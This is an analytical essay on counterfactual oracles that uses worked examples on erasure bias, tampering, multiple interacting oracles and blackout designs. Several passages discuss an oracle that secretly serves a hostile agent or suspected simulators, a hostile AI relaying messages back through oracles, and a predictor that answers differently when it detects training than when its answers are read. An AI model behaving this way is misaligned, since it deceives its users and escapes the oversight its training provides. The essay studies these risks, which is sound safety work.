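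One form of backtracking gives the trained average even then. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention setting P_B(u\* | u) = P(u\*), which makes the hypothetical background independent of the actual one. It follows from their definitions that the expected outcome, supposing a question q and an erasure, is exactly 𝔼[Y | q, E = 1], no matter who chose the erased episodes or why. A designer could therefore always call the average a counterfactual, but von Kügelgen and colleagues call this choice extreme, since it disregards everything that actually happened.

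### One company and companies like it

A random draw also does not make the average depend on what actually happened. Suppose that without readers, company 20 no longer always earns exactly 6, but earns 8 if a large order arrives and 4 if none does, with equal chances, and that the network's inputs don't show whether the order will arrive. Trained on erased episodes, the network answers 6. When people read that answer, the company earns 0.7 × 8 + 3.6 = 9.2 with the order and 0.7 × 4 + 3.6 = 6.4 without it.

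Now take an episode in which people read the 6 and the company earned 9.2. Pearl's method for a single case has three steps:

1. Abduction uses the known facts to work out the background. A profit of 9.2 means that x = 8, so the order arrived.
2. Action performs the surgery E := 1.
3. Prediction solves the altered equations, which give a profit of 8.

The company would have earned 8 if an erasure had hidden the answer. The average is still 6, although all three conditions of the proof hold. The average correctly describes what happens in cases like this one when nobody reads the answer, but it is not adjusted for this company having earned 9.2.

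Subtracting the network's answer from the actual profit gives a reaction of 3.2, when it was really 1.2. For a company without the order, it gives 0.4, when the reaction is really 2.4. The estimates and the true reactions both average 1.8, so the subtraction gives the right average across many companies but the wrong figure for each one.

Abduction worked here only because the formula for each company's reaction was known, and training data cannot supply that formula. Suppose investors instead helped companies without orders, so that these earned 9.2 once people read the answer, while companies with orders earned 6.4. Erased episodes would still end in 4 or 8 equally often, and read episodes in 6.4 or 9.2 equally often. The records would look the same, but in this version the company that earned 9.2 would have earned 4 without readers. As Wang and colleagues explain, such questions depend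 on how the two potential outcomes are paired, and even a randomised experiment never shows both for the same case. Pearl gives a shortcut for linear models, in which the treatment shifts every case by the same amount. Here, subtracting the average reaction from the actual profit would give 7.4, which is wrong in both versions.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the two levels with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Over many flips, guessing tails instead of heads makes no difference to your average winnings, but on this flip it would have won you $10,000.

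People consult an oracle before the outcome exists, so they can't use the profit of 9.2 as evidence. The right figure for them is 6, unless they know something relevant that the network doesn't. Anyone who knew about the order should expect 8, and a network with the order among its inputs would predict 8 too. Pearl treats the two levels as ends of one scale, which differ only in how much is known about the case. An investigation into whether a published forecast ruined a particular bank is at the end where more is known, and an oracle trained on erased episodes cannot settle it.

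### Which world did the designers intend?

The do(E = 1) in the proof sets only one variable, the erasure of one answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's world where nobody saw the prediction could be any of the following hypothetical situations, and designers might want any of them.

| Intended world | What would have to differ from actual history | Which training episodes show it |
|---|---|---|
| This answer unread | The result of one draw | Every erased episode |
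| All current answers unread | The results of all the draws made at about the same time | Only episodes in which all those draws happened to be erasures |
| No oracle ever consulted | Years of questions, answers and habits | None |
| No oracle possible | Technology, law or nature, in some unspecified way | None |

In general, these conditions make the average match only the world in which this answer is unread, not the world in which all current answers are unread. If the device hides each answer independently with probability 1/10, and people have twenty questions open at once, it hides all twenty with probability 10⁻²⁰, so training will never include such an episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the smallest case of this problem, which has two oracles. They want 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], the expectation when both answers stay hidden, but the first oracle is rewarded for reporting 𝔼[F | E₁], the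 expectation when its own answer stays hidden.

Condition 1, read strictly, removes this difference. If no other answer influences company 20, its profit is the same in both worlds, whether or not the other answers are hidden. But the random draw doesn't prevent other answers from having an influence. If they do, separate draws still ensure that the average describes a definite situation, in which an erasure hides this answer while people still read most of the others.

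A world where nobody ever consulted an oracle can differ from the erased episodes even when episodes do not influence one another. Without an oracle, financial analysts might publish their own forecasts. If they forecast a profit of 5 for company 20, and investors reacted as they do to the oracle's forecasts, the company would earn 4.2 + 3 = 7.2. In an erased episode, those analysts may have changed careers long ago, in which case investors see no forecast from anyone and the company earns 6.

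Another problem with removing the oracle, Rubi and Johannes point out, is that people would still want their questions answered and so would have a reason to build one. A predictor that took this into account would again be describing a world with an oracle. Rubi and Johannes consider replacing the oracle's answer with that of a simpler system that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The proof still holds if the simple answer is occasionally published at random in place of the oracle's and the network trains on those episodes. The predictions would then describe how people react to the simple answer, which is still not the same as a world without any answer.

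The other way to stop people from building a new oracle is to suppose that no oracle is possible. Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for this, since no random draw can resolve a question in a world where oracles cannot exist. The supposition is also hard to state. Like the one about tailless kangaroos, it concerns no particular time, so Lewis's cruder rule doesn't apply. Oracles might be impossible because computers are too slow, because a treaty bans them or because prediction itself is harder, and profits could differ in each case. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl notes that his original definition excludes suppositions of the form "had X been this or that", which Lewis's account allows. He extends his definition with a rule for shifting probability among possible worlds. Designers who wanted a world without oracles would have to decide how much weight to give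 each reason for their absence. Even then, Rubi and Johannes expect answers from that world to be useful only for some purposes. A world without AI might still produce good research on making AI safe, but it would offer little on how to delay the deployment of advanced AI.

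## What if the choice of episodes to erase carries information?

Operators need answers most when their questions are urgent, so they may exempt urgent questions from random erasure. The erased episodes are then no longer a representative sample of all episodes. The network still learns the average outcome of its erased episodes, but that average no longer equals the expected outcome if an answer were erased regardless of the circumstances.

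### Sparing the urgent questions

Suppose a port asks an oracle every week how many ships it will unload. One week in five is a crisis, with a storm or a strike. When nobody reads a forecast, the port unloads 100 ships in an average calm week and 60 in an average crisis. The operators erase the answer in 10% of calm weeks but in only 1% of crises, and none of the network's inputs show which kind of week it is.

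Out of 10,000 weeks, 8,000 are calm and 2,000 are crises, so erasures hide 800 answers in calm weeks and 20 in crises. Crises make up 20/820, or 2.4%, of the erased weeks, and the network learns to answer

(800 × 100 + 20 × 60)/820 = 99.0.

The designers wanted the average over all weeks if nobody read the answers, which is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. The figure of 99 is correct for the weeks in which erasures happened, but those weeks were unusually calm.

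If the network could see the crisis, it would need no correction. Within each kind of week the draw is still random, so it would answer 100 in calm weeks and 60 in crises, although the 60 would rest on only 20 episodes. For a network that can't see the crisis, the designers can divide each erased week's loss by π, the probability that the draw would erase that week's answer. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. An erased calm week then counts ten times, since it stands for ten calm weeks of which nine escaped erasure, and an erased crisis counts a hundred times. The best answer becomes

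(800 × 10 × 100 + 20 × 100 × 60)/(800 × 10 + 20 × 100) = 92.

To see why this works in general, let C be the kind of week and E be 1 in an erased week and 0 otherwise. If erasure is independent of Y(erased) within each kind of week, then

𝔼[E·Y/π(C)] = 𝔼[π(C)·𝔼[Y(erased) | C]/π(C)] = 𝔼[Y(erased)].

The 92 is an average over all weeks, but people read answers only in the 9,180 weeks without an erasure, and 21.6% of those are crises. In those weeks, the average would be 91.4 if nobody read the answers. Designers who want the second average can use the weight (1 − π)/π instead.

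Weighting makes the answer depend heavily on a few episodes. If one of the 20 erased crises had ended with no ships instead of 60, the unweighted answer would fall by 0.07 and the weighted one by 0.6. A shorter history may contain no erased crises to weight. In 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, the port has about 100 crises, and the chance that the draw erases none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

If the operators never erase answers in a crisis, π is zero and the weight doesn't exist. All the erased weeks are calm, so the network answers 100. Someone who knew only that a crisis week brings between 0 and 100 ships could conclude that the intended answer lies between 80 and 100, but the training records could not narrow that range further.

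Weighting also fails when the recorded probability is wrong. Suppose a device erases 10% of answers every week, but during crises the staff retrieve nine out of ten hidden answers from storage and read them. The true rates are again 10% in normal weeks and 1% in crises, but the logged rate is always 10%, so every week gets the same weight and the answer stays at 99. If the staff had instead set the device to 1% before the draw, and it had logged that number, weighting would have worked even if nobody had written down the reason. Among weeks with the same logged probability, chance alone would then determine which answers stay hidden. Operators can therefore safely change the probability of an erasure, as long as they keep it above zero and don't interfere with the result.

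### What a missing answer does

Even when a fair draw keeps the state of the world from influencing which answers are erased, an erasure can still change what happens. Suppose the port would unload 92 ships in an average week for which nobody expected a forecast. When staff expect one and find it missing on Monday, they wait until Wednesday to book crane crews, and the port unloads 5 fewer ships. The network therefore learns to answer 87. Weighting cannot correct for the delay, because it happens in every erased week.

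The figure of 87 is right for a world in which an erasure hides this answer from people who were waiting for it, but wrong for one in which the port routinely plans without forecasts. The figure also makes the forecast's content look more influential than it is, because part of the difference between read and erased weeks comes from staff having something to read on Monday.

Several erasures in a row can have larger effects. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, a post that announced Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a commenter suggested that the oracle should assume that all its future answers will go unread, not only the present one, so that nobody would have to stop a user called Alice from repeating a question. The reply was that such an oracle would describe a world in which Alice keeps asking and every answer is erased. She would probably be very frustrated by then, and her behaviour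 in that improbable world would determine all the answers that people read.

One way to reduce such effects is to delay the news of an erasure. sandfort, an entrant in *Contest*, proposed an oracle that chooses when, within a fixed period, to send people an alert. If an erasure blocks the alert, people find out only at the end of the period, when they enter the time at which they wish they had received it. The oracle's penalty is the square of the difference between that time and the one it chose. For example, the alert could warn a research team that continuing its programme would produce dangerous results. Until the alert is due, the team has heard nothing whether or not an erasure happens, so its work is the same in both cases. After that, the silence may lead the team to suspect an erasure, for instance if it has heard nothing after nine months and alerts nearly always come within six.

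Other participants in the contest wanted erasures to have side effects. One proposed "erasure insurance", which would pay out whenever an erasure happened. Erasures are rare, so the premiums would be low, and the payout would fund measures that the operators could not afford in every episode, such as protecting the scoring system from attack. The same participant also considered erasing the answers only when a randomly chosen string turns out to be a useful, constructive proof that P = NP. Such a proof would give the operators fast methods for a huge class of hard computing problems in every erased episode. The participant conceded that even the oracle might have trouble predicting such a world. A network that learns from actual erasures would almost certainly never get an episode to learn from.

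An accident can also both hide an answer and change the outcome. Suppose the draw hides one answer in 100 and power cuts hide another one in 200. A power cut also stops the cranes, so the port unloads 30 fewer ships that week. If the operators train on every week in which nobody saw the answer, a third of those weeks contain a power cut, and the network answers about 82 instead of 92. The operators can fix this by selecting training weeks by the result of the draw, not by whether anyone saw the answer, so that power cuts are no more common in the training weeks than in other weeks.

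### Tampering that leaves the same record

Selecting weeks by the draw works only if nobody can forge the record of the draw. Suppose the operators erase one answer in a million, and equally often, in other episodes, an intruder tampers with the system and leaves a record that looks exactly like an erasure. Half of the apparently erased episodes then come from the intruder. If the intruder always records an outcome of zero, a predictor trained on those episodes answers 46 where it should answer 92.

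If designed erasures have probability d and tampering has probability t, the intruder's share is t/(d + t). Raising d to one in a thousand cuts that share to 0.1%, and the answer recovers to 91.9. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument, P(E) multiplied the expected reward without changing the best answer, so erasures could apparently be as rare as the operators liked. Once tampering is possible, designed erasures have to be much more common than anything else that leaves the same record. Even without tampering, they have to be fairly common for training, because with a thousand questions a day and a rate of one in a million, the operators would wait nearly three years on average for a single training episode.

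Tampering with 0.1% of erased episodes is harmless when the predictor is asked for an average, but may not be when it is asked for a text. Suppose people ask for the most likely wording of a 100-word message, and the best guess at each word is right only half the time. The most likely honest message then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. An intruder who always inserts the same message can make it the most likely one by tampering with only slightly more than one in 10³⁰ erased episodes.

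Attackers can also bias the records by destroying some of them. One entry in *Contest*, "Pre-crime", would ask the oracle to predict crimes so that people could prevent them, and score it against a database of the crimes that happened after an erasure. Its author noted that the oracle could not predict a crime that disabled the oracle or its training. Suppose attackers strike in 5 of 100 erased weeks and destroy the scorer in 4 of them. The surviving records cover 96 weeks and contain one attack, so the predictor learns a rate of about 1%. If someone knows that only one attack in five leaves a record, inverse weighting restores the true rate of 5%. If every attack destroys the scorer, there are no recorded attacks to weight.

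Another participant suggested rewarding the oracle immediately as if an attack were certain, then correcting the reward later if the scorer still worked. In the example, the four destroyed weeks would keep their provisional label, which would give the right rate of 5% as long as the label itself survived. The entry's author replied that this might work for an oracle that people could directly program to care about its reward. An oracle that learns by training is different, because any oracle still running has a history in which forecasts of a successful attack lost their reward. The author thought such an oracle could still be useful if attacks sometimes fail. It would forecast a failed attack, which people could take as a warning if they remembered that the attack might well succeed.

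A hostile party that controls the outcome itself does not need to forge or destroy records. Another entrant proposed that people should respond to an erasure by waiting a week and then writing the most useful message they could to their past selves, which the oracle would predict. The entrant also warned that a hostile AI might arise after the erasure and write the message. A perfectly accurate oracle would then deliver the AI's message to people in a read episode, where the AI might not yet exist. Several oracles with overlapping prediction periods could relay such messages back from decades ahead. The entrant concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers.

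Others found this too absolute, since using such an oracle might still be the best option available. One reply was that the hostile AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain power in a world where the erasure never happened, and it might not choose to. The discussion also produced a rule against relays. Whenever an erasure hides a prediction about the next N days, the operators stop using oracles for N days and compensate their clients from the erasure insurance. The entrant called this a big improvement, but it does not stop an AI that arises within those N days from writing the message. The rule would also make the answers describe a world in which people do without oracles for N days.

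### Does the predictor ask why its answer was erased?

So far the tampering has affected the predictor through its training records. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists two worries about how merely expecting tampering could change an oracle's answers. In the first, the oracle foresees that a hostile agent on Earth, such as a misaligned AI or an unfriendly government, will gain control of its training data or reward, so it gives answers that benefit that agent at its users' expense. In the second, the oracle concludes that it probably lives in a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at a particular moment, and it answers accordingly. Because the oracle on the real Earth reasons in the same way, its answer there might give the simulators control of the world. Dai did not think either worry was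 specific to counterfactual oracles.

Both worries assume a predictor that reasons about where its score comes from. When told that an erasure has happened, such a predictor infers the possible causes. It can give designed erasures and tampering a probability of one half each, even if its training records contain no tampering. A predictor that only fits frequencies would answer 92 from the same records. Its answer would change only after tampered episodes entered the training data, and only in proportion to their number, because future tampering can't affect its weights.

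The two predictors don't differ over the port's crises, though, since both answer 99. The reasoning predictor uses the fact that operators avoid erasing answers to urgent questions to infer that the week is probably calm. The other answers 99 because 97.6% of its erased weeks were calm. They differ only over causes of erasure that are missing from the training records or appear there at an unrepresentative rate.

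How serious Dai's worries are for a trained network depends on which kind of predictor training produces. Clean records cannot show which, because both kinds fit them equally well. In the discussion under *Contest*, one participant objected to arguments that start from what a reward-seeking model would want, and preferred to ask whether a model with the feared property exists and whether training would find it. By that standard, Dai's two scenarios are possible, but no one has shown how training would lead to the predictor they require. Training would not reliably remove such a predictor either. A commenter under Dai's post described an oracle that tries to bring about many "luckier" copies of itself, which are almost certain to get the best possible score, for example because they run on very reliable hardware. Another answered that training penalises such behaviour if it appears in training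 episodes. But an oracle that gave accurate answers until a particular moment would incur no penalty before then.

Raising the erasure rate makes a reasoning predictor less inclined to blame an intruder on Earth, but no less inclined to suspect simulators. If the predictor believes every real episode has 99 simulated copies, and the simulators will change the label in all of them, it expects a changed label with 99% probability. A higher erasure rate would not alter this probability, because erasures would become more frequent in the simulations too.

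Another entrant in the contest proposed limiting the damage when the operators publish the answers. The method comes from differential privacy, techniques for answering questions about a database without exposing any one person's entry. The operators draw 100 sample messages from the oracle and publish only a randomised summary, such as roughly how many sound panicked. They add enough noise that replacing one message changes the probability of any published result by at most 1%. If a hostile AI wrote ten of the messages, it could change those probabilities by only about 10%. Another participant objected that this would rule out many of the uses people want, since nobody could read the messages themselves.

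A predictor with a causal model could also treat the erasure as an intervention. Under do(E = 1), the erasure is no longer evidence of a calm week or of an intruder, so the port's answer is 92. If erasures happen only in the system's planning model, as in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, no real answer is erased, so staff have nothing to wait for and an intruder has no erasure record to forge. But the system then gets no outcomes from weeks in which people really had no answer, so its predictions depend entirely on how well it models what they would have done.

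## Which read answers are still present in an "erased" world?

Even when the draw is fair and the records are accurate, an erasure hides only one answer, and people still read all the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then learn to predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

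### Two oracles and one company

Company 20 earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if people read a forecast of o. Suppose the operators of oracle A ignore the warning and ask oracle B whenever an erasure hides A's answer. A separate draw hides one in ten of B's answers. B trains only on episodes in which people have read nothing from either oracle, so it learns 6. In nine out of ten of A's erased episodes, people read that 6 and the company earns 7.8. In the tenth, B's answer is hidden too and the company earns 6. A therefore learns the average, 7.62.

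The distortion is larger when it runs both ways. Let people consult both oracles every time, with separate draws that each hide one answer in ten, and let them act on whichever answer remains. Episodes in which people read both answers train neither oracle, so it doesn't matter here how people would combine them. In A's erased episodes, B's answer is also hidden 10% of the time, so A learns

o_A = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9(4.2 + 0.6o_B) = 4.38 + 0.54o_B,

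and B learns the same with the letters swapped. Both equations hold only when each oracle answers 4.38/0.46 = 9.52.

A single network trained on all its episodes without an erasure flag, at the same erasure rate, also settled at 9.52. A tenth of its training outcomes were profits of 6, and the rest were profits after people had read an answer of 9.52. Each of the two oracles trains on the same mix of outcomes, except that the answer people read came from the other oracle. The loss depends only on answers and outcomes, not on whose answer moved the profit, so the single network and the two oracles settle at the same value.

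What matters for two such oracles is therefore r, the share of an oracle's erased episodes in which people read no answer from anyone. Putting r in place of e in the mixture formula gives the learned answer,

6(0.7 + 0.3r)/(0.4 + 0.6r).

An operator acting alone can't do much about r, because r depends on how often the other operator hides answers. If A's operator starts hiding half of A's answers while B's operator stays at one in ten, A's answer falls from 9.52 to 8.51 and B's falls to 7.65. B gets most of the benefit, even though A's users give up far more answers.

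Adding more oracles makes the problem worse. If people act on the average of the answers they can read, the answers settle at 10.39 with three oracles that have separate draws, and at 10.49 with four. As the number of oracles grows, the answers approach 10.5, the forecast that comes true once people read it.

One draw that hides every oracle's answer at once makes r equal to 1 and restores 6. A commenter under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* saw the need for this. Unless the operators use the same random numbers in the same way, the commenter argued, the oracles learn from each other, because an erasure of one leaves the rest readable. Asked for a specific example, the commenter suggested several groups that each build their own oracle for the stock market. Armstrong and O'Rourke already have the shared draw for a single oracle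 that answers m questions together, with the reward

R = I_E(S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

To share a draw, competing firms need a public source of random numbers and a promise to obey it, but the shared draw doesn't have to work perfectly. If one in ten of each oracle's erasures fails to hide the other's answer, both oracles settle at 6.19.

### Retraining on one another's effects

Two oracles that both start at 6 approach 9.52 in the same steps as the unflagged network. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, work out when predictors that retrain on data the others have influenced will settle down. They build a matrix with a row and a column for each predictor. Each entry bounds how far a change in the column predictor's published answer can move the row predictor's next answer. For the two oracles, the diagonal entries are 0 because erasure keeps an oracle's answer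 from affecting the outcomes it trains on. The other two entries are each 0.54, the reaction of 0.6 times the 90% of episodes in which people read the other oracle's answer.

The spectral radius of the matrix is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if it is below 1, retraining converges from any starting point to a single joint equilibrium. Here it is 0.54. When the operators ask B only after hiding A's answer, influence runs only one way, so the radius is 0 and the answers of 7.62 and 6 are final after two rounds. Earlier convergence tests combined all the influences into one number. Four oracles in a ring, each affected only by its neighbour at a strength of 0.54, would fail such a test with a score of 1.08, although their spectral radius is also 0.54.

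With a stronger reaction, the answers may not converge. If company 20 earned 4.2 + 1.2o after people read o, a lone oracle trained on erased episodes would still answer 6, but two oracles with separate draws would have a spectral radius of 1.08. Their answers would go from 6 to 10.86 to 16.11, with each increase 8% larger than the last. Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that above the threshold no other retraining rule is sure to help. They construct systems in which every learner that sees only its own data accumulates losses in proportion to time, over a horizon that lengthens as the radius approaches 1.

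Better learning would not bring the two oracles back to 6 in the milder case either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if every predictor does about as well on its own observed losses as the best fixed model would have, their joint history of models is close to performatively stable. For company 20 the stable answer is 9.52, and an oracle that reaches it has learned its training data correctly.

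The update rule makes no difference with two separate oracles, although it determined whether the unflagged network ended at 9.52 or at 8.66. For settings with several deployers, Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast the stable equilibrium with a Nash equilibrium, in which no deployer would switch models even after accounting for how the switch would affect its own data. Here both equilibria are at 9.52 because neither oracle's answer affects the outcomes used to score it.

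Copies of one oracle could be an exception. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a causal oracle, which counts only the effects of its own answer, from an acausal one, which also counts what its answer implies about its copies' answers. If A and B are copies, an acausal A would assume, for each answer it considers, that people will read the same answer from B. It then minimises the same loss as the unflagged network that counted the reaction, so it again answers 8.66. Rubi and Johannes hope that training yields causal oracles by default, but they concede that a smart acausal oracle would behave like a causal one on training examples where the outcomes don't depend on the predictions.

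Using several oracles can also bring back the problem of multiple self-confirming forecasts. Imagine a share that trades at 100 when investors have no forecast, at 120 when they read a forecast above 100, and at 80 when they read one below. A single oracle trained on its erased episodes answers 100. Two oracles with separate draws settle at 118 if both start above 100, and at 82 if both start below. If one starts above and the other below, and they retrain at the same time, they swap places every round. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this example, because the price jumps at 100 and no finite entry in the matrix can bound a jump.

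### Questions that give the answer away

All of this can happen with a single oracle. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question, and so to ask again, perhaps in other words, when an answer is erased. If people keep rephrasing the question about company 20 until they get an answer, every erased episode ends with somebody reading a forecast, even though nobody has tampered with the draw and the erased answer itself stays hidden. Then r is 0 and the network learns 10.5, as if there had been no erasures. If they succeed half the time, it learns 7.29.

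A hidden prediction can also leak through the answer to a different question. For example, an investor who reads that company 20 will pay 1.5 in tax, at a rate of 25%, can work out that its profit will be 6. Rubi and Johannes treat rephrasing as a special case of such logical connections between answers. The operators therefore have to draw once for a whole subject, rather than for each question as worded, and keep the result in force until the outcome is known.

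Reading the answer to one question can change the outcome of another, even when neither answer reveals the other. For example, investors who read a good forecast for a rival of company 20 may move their money there. Suppose company 20's result falls by a tenth of the rival's forecast whenever investors read that forecast. If the forecast is 10 and investors read it 90% of the time, the episodes in which company 20's own forecast is erased average 6 − 0.9 = 5.1. This time the learned answer is too low for a world without forecasts, where the average would be 6.

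Experimenters meet the same difficulty when they test a change on only some members of a market. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured it on Airbnb, which wanted to know how a higher platform fee for hosts would affect bookings. If each listing is randomly assigned the higher fee independently of the others, guests put off by one of those listings can book a nearby listing without it. The listings without the higher fee then gain bookings because of the experiment, so the difference between the two groups overstates how many bookings the fee would lose.

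To measure the bias, the researchers randomised the fee in two ways within one experiment. They grouped similar listings into clusters and divided the clusters at random. In a quarter of the clusters, they decided who paid the fee by a separate draw for each listing. In the rest, they used one draw for each whole cluster. Randomising by listing gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Randomising by cluster reduced that estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.28. The true bias is probably larger, because guests can still switch between clusters. Airbnb's records suggest that the bias came from listings competing for the same guests rather than from hosts copying one another, since only 21.3% of hosts had looked at any listing page in their own area in a month.

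The 20% figure shows that a properly randomised experiment on a large commercial platform can be substantially wrong because the units influence one another, and that the experimenters couldn't have seen this from the separate draws alone. The figure is specific to that fee and that market, so it doesn't indicate how far off an oracle's answers would be.

For an oracle, a cluster is a group of questions whose answers affect one another's outcomes, and one random draw hides or releases all the answers in the group. This reduces statistical power, as Holtz and colleagues warn. With twenty linked questions a week and an erasure rate of 10%, separate draws and a shared weekly draw both erase about 104 answers a year. Separate draws spread those answers over about 46 weeks, but a shared draw takes them from only about five, so one unusual week can distort a fifth of the training data.

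### Answers from earlier weeks

Hiding all of this week's answers does nothing about last week's. Consider a different company, which earns 6 a week if no forecast has ever influenced it. This week's answer doesn't affect this week's profit, but whenever people read last week's answer, they invest, and this week's profit rises by 0.2 times that answer. People read nine answers in ten. The erased episodes therefore average 6 + 0.9 × 0.2o, and the network learns

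o = 6/(1 − 0.18) = 7.32.

The figure is correct for a week in which an erasure hides only the current answer, but not for a company that has had no forecasts to rely on. It also depends on the network's earlier answers, since an answer that is too high by 1 raises the next round of training outcomes by 0.18.

If the effect lasts exactly one week, the operators can hide two weeks' answers in a row and train on the second week, which gives 6. An effect that fades gradually needs a longer blackout. Suppose a read answer adds 0.1 times its value to the next week's profit, 0.05 times to the week after, and half as much each week after that. The total is still 0.2, and separate weekly draws still lead to 7.32. Waiting for a long blackout to happen by chance is impractical, because any four weeks in a row have a one in 10,000 chance of all being hidden, which works out to about once in 192 years.

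The operators can instead schedule blackouts of ten weeks, each after a long stretch of read answers. The first week of a blackout carries over 0.2o from the past, the second 0.1o, and the third 0.05o. A network trained on all ten weeks learns 6.25. If the operators discard the first three weeks of every blackout, it learns 6.04.

A switchback experiment turns a treatment on and off for a whole system. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the idea to studies from the 1930s and 1940s that alternated dairy cows' diets so that researchers could compare each cow's milk yield across diets. Online marketplaces now use switchbacks because giving everyone the same treatment at the same time prevents buyers and sellers under different treatments from influencing each other.

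Switchback experiments leave carry-over, which can make the wrong option look better. In Hu and Wager's example, a ride-sharing platform alternates between sending the nearest driver and a rule that keeps drivers where demand will be high. Just after a switch to the nearest-driver rule, drivers are still well placed because of the previous rule, so the nearest-driver rule looks better than it is. Similarly, when an oracle's blackout begins, investors are still acting on forecasts from previous weeks.

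Hu and Wager recommend discarding a burn-in period after every switch, as with the three weeks above. They show that under a standard switchback the error can't shrink faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the number of periods, so a thousand times as much data reduces the error at most tenfold. Without carry-over the error would fall about 32-fold, and with a suitable burn-in it shrinks nearly as fast.

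Choosing the burn-in requires some idea of how long the effects last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of switchbacks to find this out. An oracle's operators could do something similar by varying the length of the blackouts and looking for the length beyond which outcomes stop changing. Some markets respond too slowly for this method. Holtz and colleagues point out that Airbnb's guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, so the effects of one period carry over into the next.

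Hu and Wager's result also assumes that the effects of the system's past fade at a steady rate. If a company built a factory five years ago because of a forecast, no practical blackout will remove the factory. Their estimates also describe only the conditions during the experiment. A test run in December measures what a policy does with December's holidays and weather, and a network trained on two winter blackouts has no erased episodes from the summer in its training data.

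Long blackouts create another problem, which a ride-sharing experiment mostly avoids. People who have had no forecasts for two months start looking for them elsewhere. The oracle's earlier forecasts have the least effect in the last weeks of a blackout, but by then people are also most likely to have replaced the oracle with an analyst's newsletter.

### Hiding every oracle

Rubi and Johannes draw a pessimistic conclusion from such cases. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but people will still see the other's. Each forecast therefore has to account for the other, and the two are stable only if they come true when people read them. If both answers are occasionally erased together by chance, as in the case of company 20, the stable forecasts fall slightly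 short of this.

Letting every oracle describe a world in which it doesn't exist would not prevent this. With n oracles, each would describe a world with n − 1, in which each of those describes a world with n − 2, and so on. For company 20, a lone oracle would answer 6. With two oracles, each would answer 7.8, because in the world it describes, the other is alone and publishes 6. With three, each would answer 8.88, and with four, 9.53. Adding oracles therefore has the same effect as adding rounds of retraining on read episodes.

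A single oracle may run into the same regress, since people in a world without it would have a reason to build another. The new oracle would describe a world without itself, where people build yet another. If company 20's investors would always build another oracle, the only consistent answer is 10.5. Rubi and Johannes conclude that only a world where oracles are impossible would avoid the regress, but they don't know how to train an oracle to predict such a world.

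A commenter under their post proposed a smaller change, in which oracles would exist in the hypothetical world but nobody could ever read their predictions. People would then have no reason to build a second oracle, since it would be as useless as the first, and the world would otherwise resemble ours more closely than one without oracles. A second commenter replied that people who got no answer from the first oracle would just build one that worked. This objection depends on the difference between "this oracle gives no answer" and "no oracle gives an answer", and the second commenter thought that the latter would need something like a logical counterfactual, a supposition that contradicts what can be proved. The first commenter answered that unreadability could be like a law of nature, just as the impossibility of oracles was in the original post.

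Read that way, the proposal stops the regress, and company 20's answer is 6 provided that no human forecaster steps in. But it has the same training problem as the world without oracles, because no random draw can suspend a law of nature. The closest alternative that can produce real outcomes is a shared blackout, in which nobody can read any participating oracle for a limited time, and people know that another participating oracle wouldn't help.

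The participants would still have to decide what counts as an oracle. Rubi and Johannes doubt that anyone can cleanly separate oracles from other predictors, since trading software already makes predictions that move markets, and people can talk one another into an asset bubble without any machine. A blackout that covered two firms' oracles but not a bank's trading model would leave that model's forecasts in every training episode. Extending the blackout to the model would still leave the bank's analysts, who may have learned what to expect from years of reading the oracles' answers.

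## What does the predictor do where the training episodes leave the answer open?

Suppose the designers have dealt with other oracles and with forecasts from earlier weeks, and every erased episode shows exactly the world they intend. The training loss then determines what the predictor answers in erased episodes, but it doesn't cover read episodes, which are the ones where people use the answers.

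### Two predictors with the same loss

Company 20 earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast, and 10.5 is the only forecast that comes true once people read it. Let c be a cue, meaning anything in the network's input or internal state that is 1 whenever the training algorithm computes a loss and 0 whenever the network produces an answer for people to read. It works like an erasure flag that nobody intended. Two predictors could treat it differently:

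- A steady predictor answers 6 whatever the value of c.
- A switching predictor answers 6 when c is 1 and 10.5 when c is 0.

The steady and switching predictors both have a training loss of zero, and more erased episodes would not distinguish them. In use, the steady predictor describes a world in which nobody reads its answer, as the designers wanted. The switching predictor describes what happens once people have read its answer, so it brings back the self-confirming forecasts that the designers used erasure to avoid.

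Infinitely many other functions also fit, and a simplified version of the experiment with 26 companies shows how arbitrary the choice among them can be. In this version, Armstrong and O'Rourke's network has no hidden layer. It has one weight w_i for each company and a weight v for a 27th input, the cue c, which is 1 in training and 0 when people read the answer. Its answer for company i is w_i + v·c. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In that solution v is 325/27, or about 12, where 325 is the sum of the 26 profits without readers. The weight for company 20 is about −6, so the network correctly answers 6 in training. When people read the answer, v·c is 0 and the network predicts a loss of about 6. If the programmer had coded the cue as 0 in training and 1 in use, v would have stayed at zero and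 the network would have answered 6 in both cases.

Erased episodes contain no information about how investors react, so neither version could have arrived at 10.5 except by luck. A switching predictor has to get that information elsewhere. A language model could already have it from its earlier training text, which includes a great deal about forecasts that moved markets.

### Where a cue could come from

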